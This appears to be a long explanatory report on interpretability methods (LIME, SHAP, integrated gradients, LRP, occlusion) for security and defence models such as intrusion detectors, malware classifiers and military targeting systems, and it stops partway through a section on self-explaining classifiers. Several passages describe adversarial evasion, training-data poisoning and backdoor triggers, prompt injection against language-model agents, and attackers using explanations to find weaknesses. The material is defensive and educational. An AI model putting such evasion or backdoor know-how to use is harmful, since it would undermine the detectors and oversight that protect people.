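# Interpretability of neural networks for reliability and robustness in security and defence

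## Security uses of neural networks, how they fail, and what counts as an explanation

In machine learning, interpretability means methods that make a model's decisions or internal workings understandable to people. Some authors call this "explainability". The models are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting a large set of numbers to examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Armed forces and security companies use them to recognise malicious software, flag attacks on computer networks, find vehicles in drone video and, more recently, read documents and carry out tasks on government systems. A mistake can let an intruder in or put the wrong building on a target list, and somebody usually has a reason to cause one on purpose. Interpretability methods help the people responsible find out why a model decides as it does, diagnose its failures and make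 it harder to attack.

Intrusion detection in factories is a fairly typical case. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained a decision tree and three neural networks, all small enough to run on cheap industrial hardware, to separate attacks from ordinary traffic. On held-back data from the same network, all four reached an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of attacks that set off an alarm; 1.0 is perfect.) Hakim and colleagues then ran the same models, without retraining, on public recordings from two other networks. F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on the first and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on the second. On the second recording, the decision tree still caught 97.6% of attacks, but it raised an alarm on about 99% of all traffic.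 That recording lacks some of the fields the models expected, so part of the drop there probably comes from the format. The first recording has those fields, but the models still did badly on it.

The owner of such a detector needs to know which features of the traffic trigger its alarms, and whether those features occur on the owner's own network. Hakim and colleagues computed how much each input contributed to the decisions of the tree and of one neural network. Both depended overwhelmingly on the category of port, the number that tells a computer which service a connection is for. For the tree, the most influential input was the absence of a destination port, which appears in 40.5% of the attack traffic in the training data but in only 0.42% and 0.09% of the attack traffic on the other two networks. The researchers had already replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories to prevent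 this kind of dependence, but the models depended on the categories instead. Labelled data from one of the new networks helped the tree, whose F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64 with 14,805 examples, but one of the neural networks did not improve with any amount tried.

### Where these models are in use

A malware classifier takes measurements of a file and scores how likely it is to be malicious. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a training collection of 3.2 million files and represents each Windows program with 2,568 numbers, such as counts of byte values, sizes from the file header, and measures of suspicious strings and the digital signature. The volume of malware makes automation hard to avoid. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files every day in 2025 (cited in *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026). Many malware classifiers are large ensembles of decision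 trees rather than neural networks, but they are about as hard to interpret, and most of the same methods apply. Intrusion detectors do similar work on network traffic, usually using a summary of each connection, such as packet sizes and timing, without the content of the messages.

Object detectors for military imagery draw boxes around objects and label them. The best-known come from the Pentagon's Project Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the project's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, and that a Pentagon official credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the steps that US Army units practise with the system: they find potential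 targets, identify and locate them, narrow the list to lawful ones, rank these and assign them to firing units. Computer vision is used near the start, so its errors carry over into later steps unless a person catches them. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The detectors may well have improved since then.

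A correct detection can also mislead. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a night in 2019 when Maven detected a vehicle in a Syrian village that human observers had missed, close to a special forces raid. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two farm labourers. A third man lost his arm, and the US military rejected his claim. On this account, the detector was correct in the narrow sense that there was a vehicle. An image highlighting the pixels behind the detection would not have shown the commander who was inside.

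Language-model agents are the newest use. An agent combines a large language model, which produces text, with software that lets it search files, call other programs and run commands. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's partnership with the AI company Anthropic broke down in early 2026 over permitted uses of its model Claude, and OpenAI and xAI then made their own deals. Air Force Times described Claude as a component of Maven during the Iran campaign, where it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Language models can also read and assess reports as an analyst would. Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro reports of what programs did when run on an isolated test machine. It recognised 96% of the malicious programs but also flagged almost 9% of the harmless ones, far too many for daily use.

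### Reliability, robustness and four ways to fail

Reliability means performing as intended under ordinary conditions of use, including conditions that differ from the training data. Robustness means continuing to do so when an adversary chooses the inputs or has tampered with the training data or the model. A model can have one without much of the other. In the factory study, two of the neural networks were among the better models on one of the unfamiliar computer networks, but their accuracy fell from about 0.94 to 0.06 under a deliberate attack. The decision tree, which was the worst model on that computer network, kept about half of its accuracy. Hakim and colleagues ran this attack only once, on 100 samples per model. The attack also altered the input numbers directly, which an intruder who can only send packets may not be able to do. The gap is wide enough that the ranking under attack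 probably holds.

Shortcuts are a common cause of unreliability. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to the task, like the missing destination port. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) describes a detector that caught a surprising share of cross-site scripting attacks, in which the attacker slips a script into a web page. The evidence for such an attack is in the content of the messages, which the detector never received. Campos suspects that the detector had learned traces of the tools that generated the dataset, such as packet timing, and would miss the same attack in real traffic.

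Even a model that has learned no shortcut can fail when conditions change after training. Malware changes constantly because attackers keep modifying their programs. The usual term for this is concept drift, a change over time in the statistical properties of the data compared with the training data (Andreopoulos and Stamp, 2026, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*). Saul and colleagues found that a conventional tree-based classifier's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. Moving a model to a new setting can reduce its performance more than a year of drift. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a detector that was at least 95% accurate on each of two datasets, but less than 40% accurate when trained on one and tested on the other. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought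 It Had a 90% Success Rate* covers a test of an experimental target recogniser, which US Air Force general Daniel Simpson described in 2021. The recogniser did well until the data changed slightly, after which it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

A shortcut and a change in conditions are hard to tell apart from a model's score, because both lower it. Distinguishing them is one of the more useful things an explanation can do, since the remedies differ. Retraining on fresh data will often fix drift in conditions, but if the fresh data contain the same accidental pattern, the model will learn the shortcut again.

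An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The textbook case is an image with a faint pattern added, but malware writers have worked this way for years. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that they often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and change the code until no product flags it. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal had all missed at first. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), classes both adversarial examples and prompt injection as evasion attacks. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Prompt injection matters a good deal for agents because they read web pages and documents written by strangers.

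An adversary can also act before the model goes into service. Poisoning means putting malicious examples or false labels into the training data. It may make the model worse or plant a backdoor (also called a Trojan), which is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. For example, a detector might find tanks well except when a certain sticker is on the hull. Buyers of finished models face the same risk, since a supplier or an intermediary can alter the model. In one case cited in the NCSC guidance, researchers modified a language model to give false output and uploaded it to a public library disguised as a clean copy of a popular model. One way to look for a backdoor is trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that would activate it.

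Testers measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of triggered or altered inputs on which the attack has its intended effect. Suppose a tester adds the sticker to 200 pictures of tanks, and the detector labels 184 of them as civilian cars, as the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%. The same detector may be 97% accurate on pictures without the sticker, so a model with a backdoor can pass an ordinary acceptance test.

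### What a test score can hide

Many studies of detectors that return a score report ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless connections score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an attack and a harmless connection, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

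ROC-AUC does not account for how rare attacks are. Suppose a network has a million connections a day, 100 of them attacks, and a detector catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The detector's ROC-AUC is at least 0.89, but analysts get about 10,000 false alarms a day and only 90 real ones. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits this argument, the base-rate fallacy, to the security researcher Axelsson. Campos therefore prefers measures built on precision and recall, which show the false alarms.

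The choice of test data can mislead just as badly. One attack campaign produces thousands of nearly identical connections, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, so the test partly measures memorization. Campos obtained an F1 of 0.997 with random splits of a popular public dataset, but the best F1 was 0.596 with whole campaigns held out of training. On a corrected version of the dataset, the best result under the stricter split was 0.949, so some of the drop came from faulty labels and badly reconstructed connections. Campos tested tree-based models, but a random split would give a neural network the same advantage.

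### Inside a neural network

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into an output score through layers of simple arithmetic. One of the factory models takes 16 inputs, most of them ones and zeros that record things like "the destination port is below 1024". Each of the 16 units in its first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results together with a fixed offset, and replaces a negative total with zero:

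a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the offset. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Eight more units do the same calculation on the 16 activations, and a final layer turns their activations into two scores, one for "attack" and one for "harmless". The whole model has 426 weights and offsets, while large language models have billions.

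Training uses gradients to set the weights. A gradient is a rate of change. If raising an input by 0.01 raises the attack score by 0.03, the gradient of the score with respect to that input is 3. During training, the computer calculates how the error changes with each weight and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The same method, applied to the score and the inputs, shows which small changes to a particular connection or image would change the score most. Analysts can treat this as an explanation of the score, but attackers can also use it to choose which changes to make.

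Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that "black box" is a slightly inaccurate name for a neural network. Anyone who has the model file can inspect every weight. In a linear model, each weight belongs to one named input, so the weights can be interpreted directly. For example, a large weight on "age" in a salary predictor means that age strongly affects the prediction. In a deep network, each weight acts on mixtures of mixtures of the inputs, so it is hard to connect millions of weights to human concepts.

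### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why the model flagged a particular file. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. Researchers often produce global explanations by averaging local ones. Hakim and colleagues, for example, ranked their detectors' input features by averaging each feature's contributions over 200 individual decisions. But a feature that decides only one case in a thousand, such as a backdoor trigger, hardly shows up in an average.

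Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that they are computed afterwards for a model that was not built to be read. Post-hoc methods may score the inputs or fit a simpler surrogate model that imitates the original. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of this research in computer security, contrasts these methods with models that people can read directly, such as short rule lists and small decision trees. A readable model is its own explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and it may be very low even when the explanation is plausible.

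Rudner and Toner thought in 2021 that sticking to simpler, readable models might be the best option for the time being. However, the decision tree in the factory study, which is a readable model, learned the same port shortcut as the neural networks. Its readability made the fault easier to find but did not prevent it. Nadeem and colleagues add that a readable model stops being readable when its builders replace feature names with numbers, as some security studies do.

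Methods also differ in which parts of a model they describe. Feature attribution relates a model's inputs to its output by scoring how much each input feature contributed to one decision. For images, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the influential regions. Rudner and Toner describe a saliency map showing that a classifier identified a sailboat partly by the sea around it. Such a classifier might not recognise a boat on a trailer. A saliency map does not show which changes to the image would have changed the classifier's answer.

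Other methods study the activations between a network's input and its output. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to detect a property or behaviour, such as a hidden instruction in a prompt. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a small number of active features, which people then try to name. These methods matter most for language models, where a list of influential words often explains little about a long answer.

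### Who asks, and what access they need

What a person can find out depends on how much of the model that person can reach.

| Access | What it makes possible | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Changing the input and recording how the score moves; fitting a surrogate; slower attacks by trial and error | Anyone who can send queries, including attackers |
| Gradients | Many saliency maps; fast searches for adversarial examples and for triggers | Developers; outside testers if the supplier agrees |
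| Weights and activations | Linear probes and sparse autoencoders; gradients as well, since the weights suffice to compute them | Developers; anyone who downloads an open model |
| Training data | Searches for shortcuts, false labels and poisoned examples; showing a user similar past cases | Developers, and sometimes only the company that sold them the data |

Four groups of people ask for explanations. Developers want to find and repair faults, and normally have all the access in the table. An analyst in a security team must decide whether an alert deserves an hour of work. An operator, such as the commander in the Syrian case, acts on the output, often within minutes and with no means of examining the model. A certifier decides whether an organisation may use the model, and may depend on the supplier for anything beyond the outputs. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders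 in Explainable AI*, divide the field into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, but they also list six roles that include operators, examiners such as auditors, and people who make decisions based on a system's outputs. They argue that developers mostly want to know whether the system was built correctly, while users mostly want to know whether it does the right thing. A trace of internal activity is better suited to the developer's question, and comparison with familiar examples is better suited to the user's.

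Research effort is uneven across these groups. Of the security studies that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed, 58% aimed to support the users of a model and 22.3% its designers. Their survey also includes adversaries, an unintended audience who can use an explanation to discover a model's weaknesses or attack the explanation itself. For example, a malware author who gains access to a display explaining why a file looks malicious can learn what to change. The NCSC advises organisations to weigh what they publish about a model against its value to an attacker, and the same caution applies to the explanations they share.

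## Computing which inputs drove a decision

Many feature-attribution methods work by dividing up a model's score. Suppose a malware classifier gives 0.10 to a file with no suspicious features and 0.90 to the file on an analyst's screen. The attribution splits the difference of 0.80 into one number per feature, positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

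Here f(x) is the score for the input x, φ₀ is the starting score, and every other φ is the contribution of one feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six methods from separate lines of research produce explanations of this form, although for some of them the sum only approximates f(x).

The methods differ most in what they substitute for a feature when they remove it. A network with 16 inputs always needs 16 numbers, so the analyst has to replace the removed one with something, such as zero, an average or a value from another record. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that none is free of such assumptions. It gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Compared with a reference input of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. Compared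 with (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Both results are correct, because each measures the change from a different reference input.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the model around one input with a linear model that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure for text and images:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
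2. Make hundreds or thousands of copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the parts present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

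Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the copies z. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight π falls with distance. The user also caps the number of parts in the explanation, for example at ten, to keep it readable.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor can use it on a supplier's product. It runs the model once for each altered copy of the input. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one decision of a 1,000-tree model using 5,000 copies. Explaining one decision of a large image network took about ten minutes. Current hardware is much faster, but LIME still needs the same number of runs.

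One test of LIME used a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME ranked "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the most influential words, none of which relates to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

A LIME explanation depends most on the neighbourhood, meaning σ and the method for making the copies. For tables of numbers, a common method adds random noise to each field. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, point out that this can produce impossible traffic, such as a connection that does not use TCP but carries TCP-only flags, or one whose largest packet is smaller than its average packet. No training record looks like this, so the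 detector's scores for such copies are more or less arbitrary, but LIME still fits its linear model to them. El-Mahmoud and colleagues wrote a version that draws each copy's protocol and categories from real traffic and then corrects any impossible combinations of values. In five of 12 comparisons, the new copies reversed the sign of a standard measure of how well the explanation matched the model. They changed the sampling and added the corrections at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more.

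LIME can also miss behaviour that does not depend on any one part of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so removing patches does not reveal that the model relies on it.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had contributed unequally. Applied to a model, the rule adds the features one at a time, records how much each one raises the score, and averages these amounts over every possible order.

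As an illustration, take an invented malware classifier with three yes-or-no features. A means that the program injects code into another process, B that it contacts a new domain, and C that the file has no compile date. The classifier gives these scores:

| Features present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

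Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A, C, B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B, A, C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B, C, A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C, A, B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C, B, A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.117 | 0.367 |

Before rounding, the averages sum to 0.80, the full difference between 0.10 and 0.90. The missing compile date gets the largest share because this classifier depends on it more than on anything else. Yet it is the weakest evidence of malice, since legitimate software can also lack a date, whereas injecting code into another process is a well-known way for malware to hide. The analyst should investigate why the classifier relies on the date so heavily. The malware in the training set may have come from a collection that had lost its dates, in which case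 the classifier has learned a shortcut and the training data needs correcting.

Simpler calculations on the same eight scores give different answers. Removing each feature in turn from the complete file gives 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.30 for C. These sum to only 0.70, and the date no longer stands out. A linear fit that weights all eight scores equally gives 0.325, 0.125 and 0.375, which sum to 0.825.

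The general formula for the Shapley value of feature i, out of M features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those features are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For A in the example, it is 1/3 when A comes first, 1/6 when only B comes before A, 1/6 when only C comes before A, and 1/3 when A comes last.

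Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The contributions sum exactly to the score. A feature absent from the input gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its contribution does not fall. These properties are good reasons to prefer Shapley values in principle, but they don't specify how to compute v(S), the score with some features missing.

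Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for each of the 2ᴹ combinations of M features. A factory intrusion detector with 16 features has 65,536 combinations, which is manageable. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, but the EMBER2024 malware collection has 2,568 features. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), Lundberg and Lee's name for Shapley values applied to a model's inputs, includes several faster ways to estimate them.

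KernelSHAP works on any model and needs only outputs. It is LIME with a different weight for each copy:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of features present in the copy, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite for the copy with no features and the copy with all of them, which forces the contributions to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two copies. In the three-feature example, the other six copies each get a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns exactly 0.317, 0.117 and 0.367. With many features, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the combinations, so the result is an estimate.

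TreeSHAP works on ensembles of decision trees and needs the model file. It uses the structure of the trees to compute exact SHAP values, and its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. In *UNAD+*, Alzubi and Stahl (2026) used LIME to explain the decisions of an intrusion detector whose final stage is a random forest, a kind of tree ensemble. They chose LIME partly because they thought SHAP required more computation. KernelSHAP does require more, but SHAP on a random forest probably doesn't. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured about 14 milliseconds per explanation for SHAP on a random forest and 127 for LIME.

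The background data, which supply replacement values for missing features, usually affect a SHAP result most. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ), where wⱼ is the feature's weight and the average is over the background. Suppose that a detector adds 0.02 to the score for every failed login, and a connection has five. If the background is harmless traffic with an average of zero failed logins, the contribution is +0.10. If the background is a set of known attacks with an average of eight, the same five failed logins contribute −0.06. An analyst who wants to know why an alert differs from normal traffic therefore needs a background of normal traffic.

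Features that depend on one another also cause difficulty. One approach fills in the missing features independently of those present, which creates the same impossible records as LIME. The other fills in values that are plausible given the features present. This keeps the records realistic, but it can credit a feature that the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. Sarpong and Commey cite researchers on both sides. The first approach seems better for finding faults in a model, since the developer wants to know what the model itself computes, although some of the answer then comes from inputs that will never occur.

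### LEMNA and data that come in sequences

A single instruction in a program means little without its neighbours. Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA (local explanation method using nonlinear approximation) in 2018 for security data with such dependencies, and applied it to malware classification and the reverse-engineering of compiled programs. Like LIME, it makes altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the network's scores for them. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) describes two differences between LEMNA and LIME.

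LEMNA fits a weighted mixture of several linear models instead of one:

f(x) ≈ π₁(β₁ · x) + π₂(β₂ · x) + … + πₖ(βₖ · x)

Each β is a list of coefficients, one per feature, and the π's are the weights of the K linear models. The full version also has a noise term for each model. A mixture can follow a score that bends sharply near the input, where a single straight line would fit badly. LEMNA also uses the fused lasso, a constraint that limits the total difference between neighbouring coefficients to S. When S is small, adjacent instructions must have similar coefficients, so the explanation highlights whole passages of code. Warnecke and colleagues used three linear models and 500 copies. They set S to 0.001 for code and to 10,000, effectively no limit, for features with no natural order.

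LEMNA needs only the model's outputs, but it is slow. On three security systems, Warnecke and colleagues measured averages of between 2.6 and 6.1 seconds per explanation. On a fourth, which reads the raw instructions of Android apps, the average was over 11 minutes, and the largest app, with 530,000 features, took about an hour. The choice of S also matters, because too tight a limit spreads relevance over neighbouring features. In one malicious app, LEMNA marked 2,048 instructions as relevant, while relevance propagation, described below, marked 14.

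LEMNA has rarely been used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Mendes and Rios, 2023) summarises 36 security studies. Eleven used SHAP, eight used LIME, and only the paper that introduced LEMNA used LEMNA.

### Integrated gradients

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute the gradient of its score with respect to every input in one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as another run or two of the model. But the gradient alone can be badly misleading. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) with x = 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 0 to 0.993, so x accounts for the whole score. Yet the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, because the curve has flattened out by then. Likewise, when a detector is already certain, no small change to the input moves its score much, so every feature looks unimportant.

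Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Integrated gradients starts from a reference input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

The fraction α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. In practice, the computer evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points and takes the mean. In the example, four evenly spaced points give 0.93 and 20 give 0.991, close to the true 0.993. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the exact integral. The attributions should sum to f(x) − f(x′), so if the sum is well off, the calculation needs more points.

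The choice of reference input affects the result most. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text, and notes that one can usually find a reference with a score near zero. Zero is a poor choice for many security inputs. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature equal to its reference value always gets zero attribution, however much the model depends on it. With a black reference, the black pixels of a dark vehicle get no attribution. If the malware classifier above were a neural network that recorded a missing compile date as zero, a reference of all zeros would hide the classifier's largest fault. Research cited by Sarpong and Commey found that changing the reference from zero to the average input could reverse the sign of most attributions.

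Categorical features cause a different problem, because the path from "not TCP" to "TCP" passes through an impossible connection that is half TCP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues avoided this by switching each category in a single step and changing only the continuous features gradually. Their reference was a real training record that the model scored close to its decision threshold. The extra work increased the time per explanation from 0.7 to about 55 milliseconds, which is still quick. Integrated gradients does not work on decision trees, because their scores jump in steps and have no useful gradient.

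### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Both methods trace the score back through the network in a single backward pass, so they avoid the repeated gradient calculations of integrated gradients. They need the network's weights and activations, and a rule for every kind of operation in the network.

DeepLIFT runs the network on the real input and on a reference input, and compares the activations. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 1) has an activation of 2 for a real input of x = 3 and 0 for a reference of x = 0. DeepLIFT divides the change in activation by the change in input to get a multiplier of 2/3, then multiplies this by the change in input to get a contribution of 2, which matches the change in activation. Multiplying the gradient at x = 3, which is 1, by the input would give 3 instead. DeepLIFT combines these multipliers from the output back to the inputs, so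 that the contributions sum to the difference between the network's output scores for the two inputs. The result depends on the reference, much as it does with integrated gradients.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the output score and divides it among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the inputs. The total stays the same at every layer. The basic rule is

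Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σ zⱼ ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Rⱼ is the share, or relevance, of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the activation of input i times the weight connecting it to that unit. Σ zⱼ is the total the unit receives from its inputs. If a unit with a relevance of 0.8 receives 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2.

The rule produces very large shares when the inputs to a unit nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1 and the shares become 24 and −23.2. A common variant adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator to prevent this, and other variants give extra weight to positive contributions. An LRP result therefore depends most on the rule chosen for each layer. The method has no explicit reference input, but Lundberg and Lee note that it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero, so the problems of a zero reference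 can also arise in LRP.

### Masking parts of an image

For imagery, the most direct method is occlusion, which covers part of the image with a patch, slides the patch across the image, and records how much the model's score drops at each position. On an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a patch 50 pixels wide that moves 25 pixels at a time has 1,521 positions. If the model takes 20 milliseconds per image, one saliency map takes about 30 seconds.

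RISE uses random masks that each hide many parts of the image at once. The importance of pixel i is

(1 / Np) Σ f(masked image) · zᵢ

N is the number of masks, p is the chance that a mask leaves a pixel visible, and zᵢ is 1 if pixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The result is, in effect, the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible. Random masks can reveal when the model's output depends on two regions together, which a single sliding patch may miss. Both methods need only the model's outputs, and a computer can process the masks in parallel.

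These methods were made for classifiers, which return one score per label. An object detector returns a list of boxes, so the analyst first has to choose a box to explain. After each mask, a program finds the new box that best overlaps the chosen one. The score can be the degree of overlap multiplied by the new box's confidence in the same label. A mask that makes the detector miss the vehicle, shift the box or change the label will lower this score. If the detector missed a vehicle in the original image, there is no box to choose, but the analyst can draw one by hand and look for masks that produce a detection there. If the detector finds the vehicle once a patch of bright ground is covered, the ground was probably interfering with the detection.

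The size and filling of the masks matter most. A 50-pixel patch covers an entire 20-pixel truck, so the map can show that the truck mattered but not which part. The model may process a black patch on pale desert as a shadow or a building, and that alone may change the score. Blurring the hidden region or filling it with generated background is more realistic, but a generator is another model to check. Repeating the map with two kinds of filling is an easy precaution.

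### Choosing a method

Some methods are too slow for routine use. Warnecke and colleagues timed six methods on a neural network that detects Android malware. LRP took 0.008 seconds per decision, integrated gradients 0.11, LEMNA 4.6 and SHAP, in its output-only form, 9.1. At 10,000 alarms a day, a security team would need less than two minutes of computing with LRP and more than 25 hours with SHAP on the same processor. The figures for SHAP and LEMNA exclude the time needed to make the altered copies and run the model on them. A team could still use the slow methods on the few alerts that an analyst investigates.

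Auditors can sometimes work around missing access. Warnecke and colleagues trained substitute networks to copy the outputs of two malware detectors and applied LRP to the substitutes. On average, the substitute shared about 70% of its ten most important features with the original for the Android detector, and about 55% for a detector of malicious PDF files. Such explanations may help an auditor find leads, but a supplier could fairly object to them as evidence about the product because they describe the substitute.

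The times below are orders of magnitude from Warnecke and colleagues and from El-Mahmoud and colleagues, except the image times, which assume 20 milliseconds per run. The last column lists what an analyst should record with every explanation, because nobody can interpret or repeat the result without it.

| Data and model | Access | Method | Time per alert | Choice to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
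| Table of features, tree ensemble | Model file | TreeSHAP | Milliseconds | Background data |
| Table of features, neural network | Weights | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP | Up to about 0.1 seconds | Reference input; for LRP, the rules |
| Table of features, any model | Outputs | LIME, or KernelSHAP if the contributions must sum to the score | About 0.1 seconds for LIME, up to 10 seconds for KernelSHAP | Neighbourhood or background data |
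| Program code, neural network | Weights | Integrated gradients or LRP | Under a second | Reference input or rules |
| Program code, any model | Outputs | LEMNA | Seconds to an hour | Limit on neighbouring coefficients |
| Images, neural network | Weights | Integrated gradients | Seconds | Reference image |
| Images, any model | Outputs | Occlusion or RISE | Half a minute or more | Size and filling of the masks |

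## Building a classifier that gives its own reasons

LIME, SHAP and the other methods above explain a model that is already trained. The alternative is to build a model whose decisions pass through parts a person can read, such as a short list of rules or a comparison with typical cases. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a separate explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell which ones. Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. On tables of meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones if the data is carefully prepared.

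The usual objection to a classifier that gives its own reasons is that it loses accuracy or flexibility. Grosof (2026) accepts that there is a trade-off in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a briefing from the US defence research agency DARPA. Machine learning applies to almost anything but is error-prone and hard to explain. Logical rules are easy to check, but they suit fewer problems and become slow to compute when they express complicated ideas. Two designs from 2026 give an idea of how much a readable model loses on security data.

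### XSEC: comparison with learned prototypes

XSEC is a neural network for tables of security features, which Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, tested on five datasets. It compares each case with prototypes, which are typical patterns that it has learned for each class:

1. A mask, which is a list of ones and zeros, keeps some of the features and blanks out the rest. Every prototype has its own mask.
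2. An encoder, which is an ordinary neural network, turns the remaining features into a new list of numbers, usually 128 of them.
3. The model measures the distance between this list and the prototype, which is a list of the same length, and converts it into a similarity score.
4. A final layer combines the similarity scores into a probability for each class.

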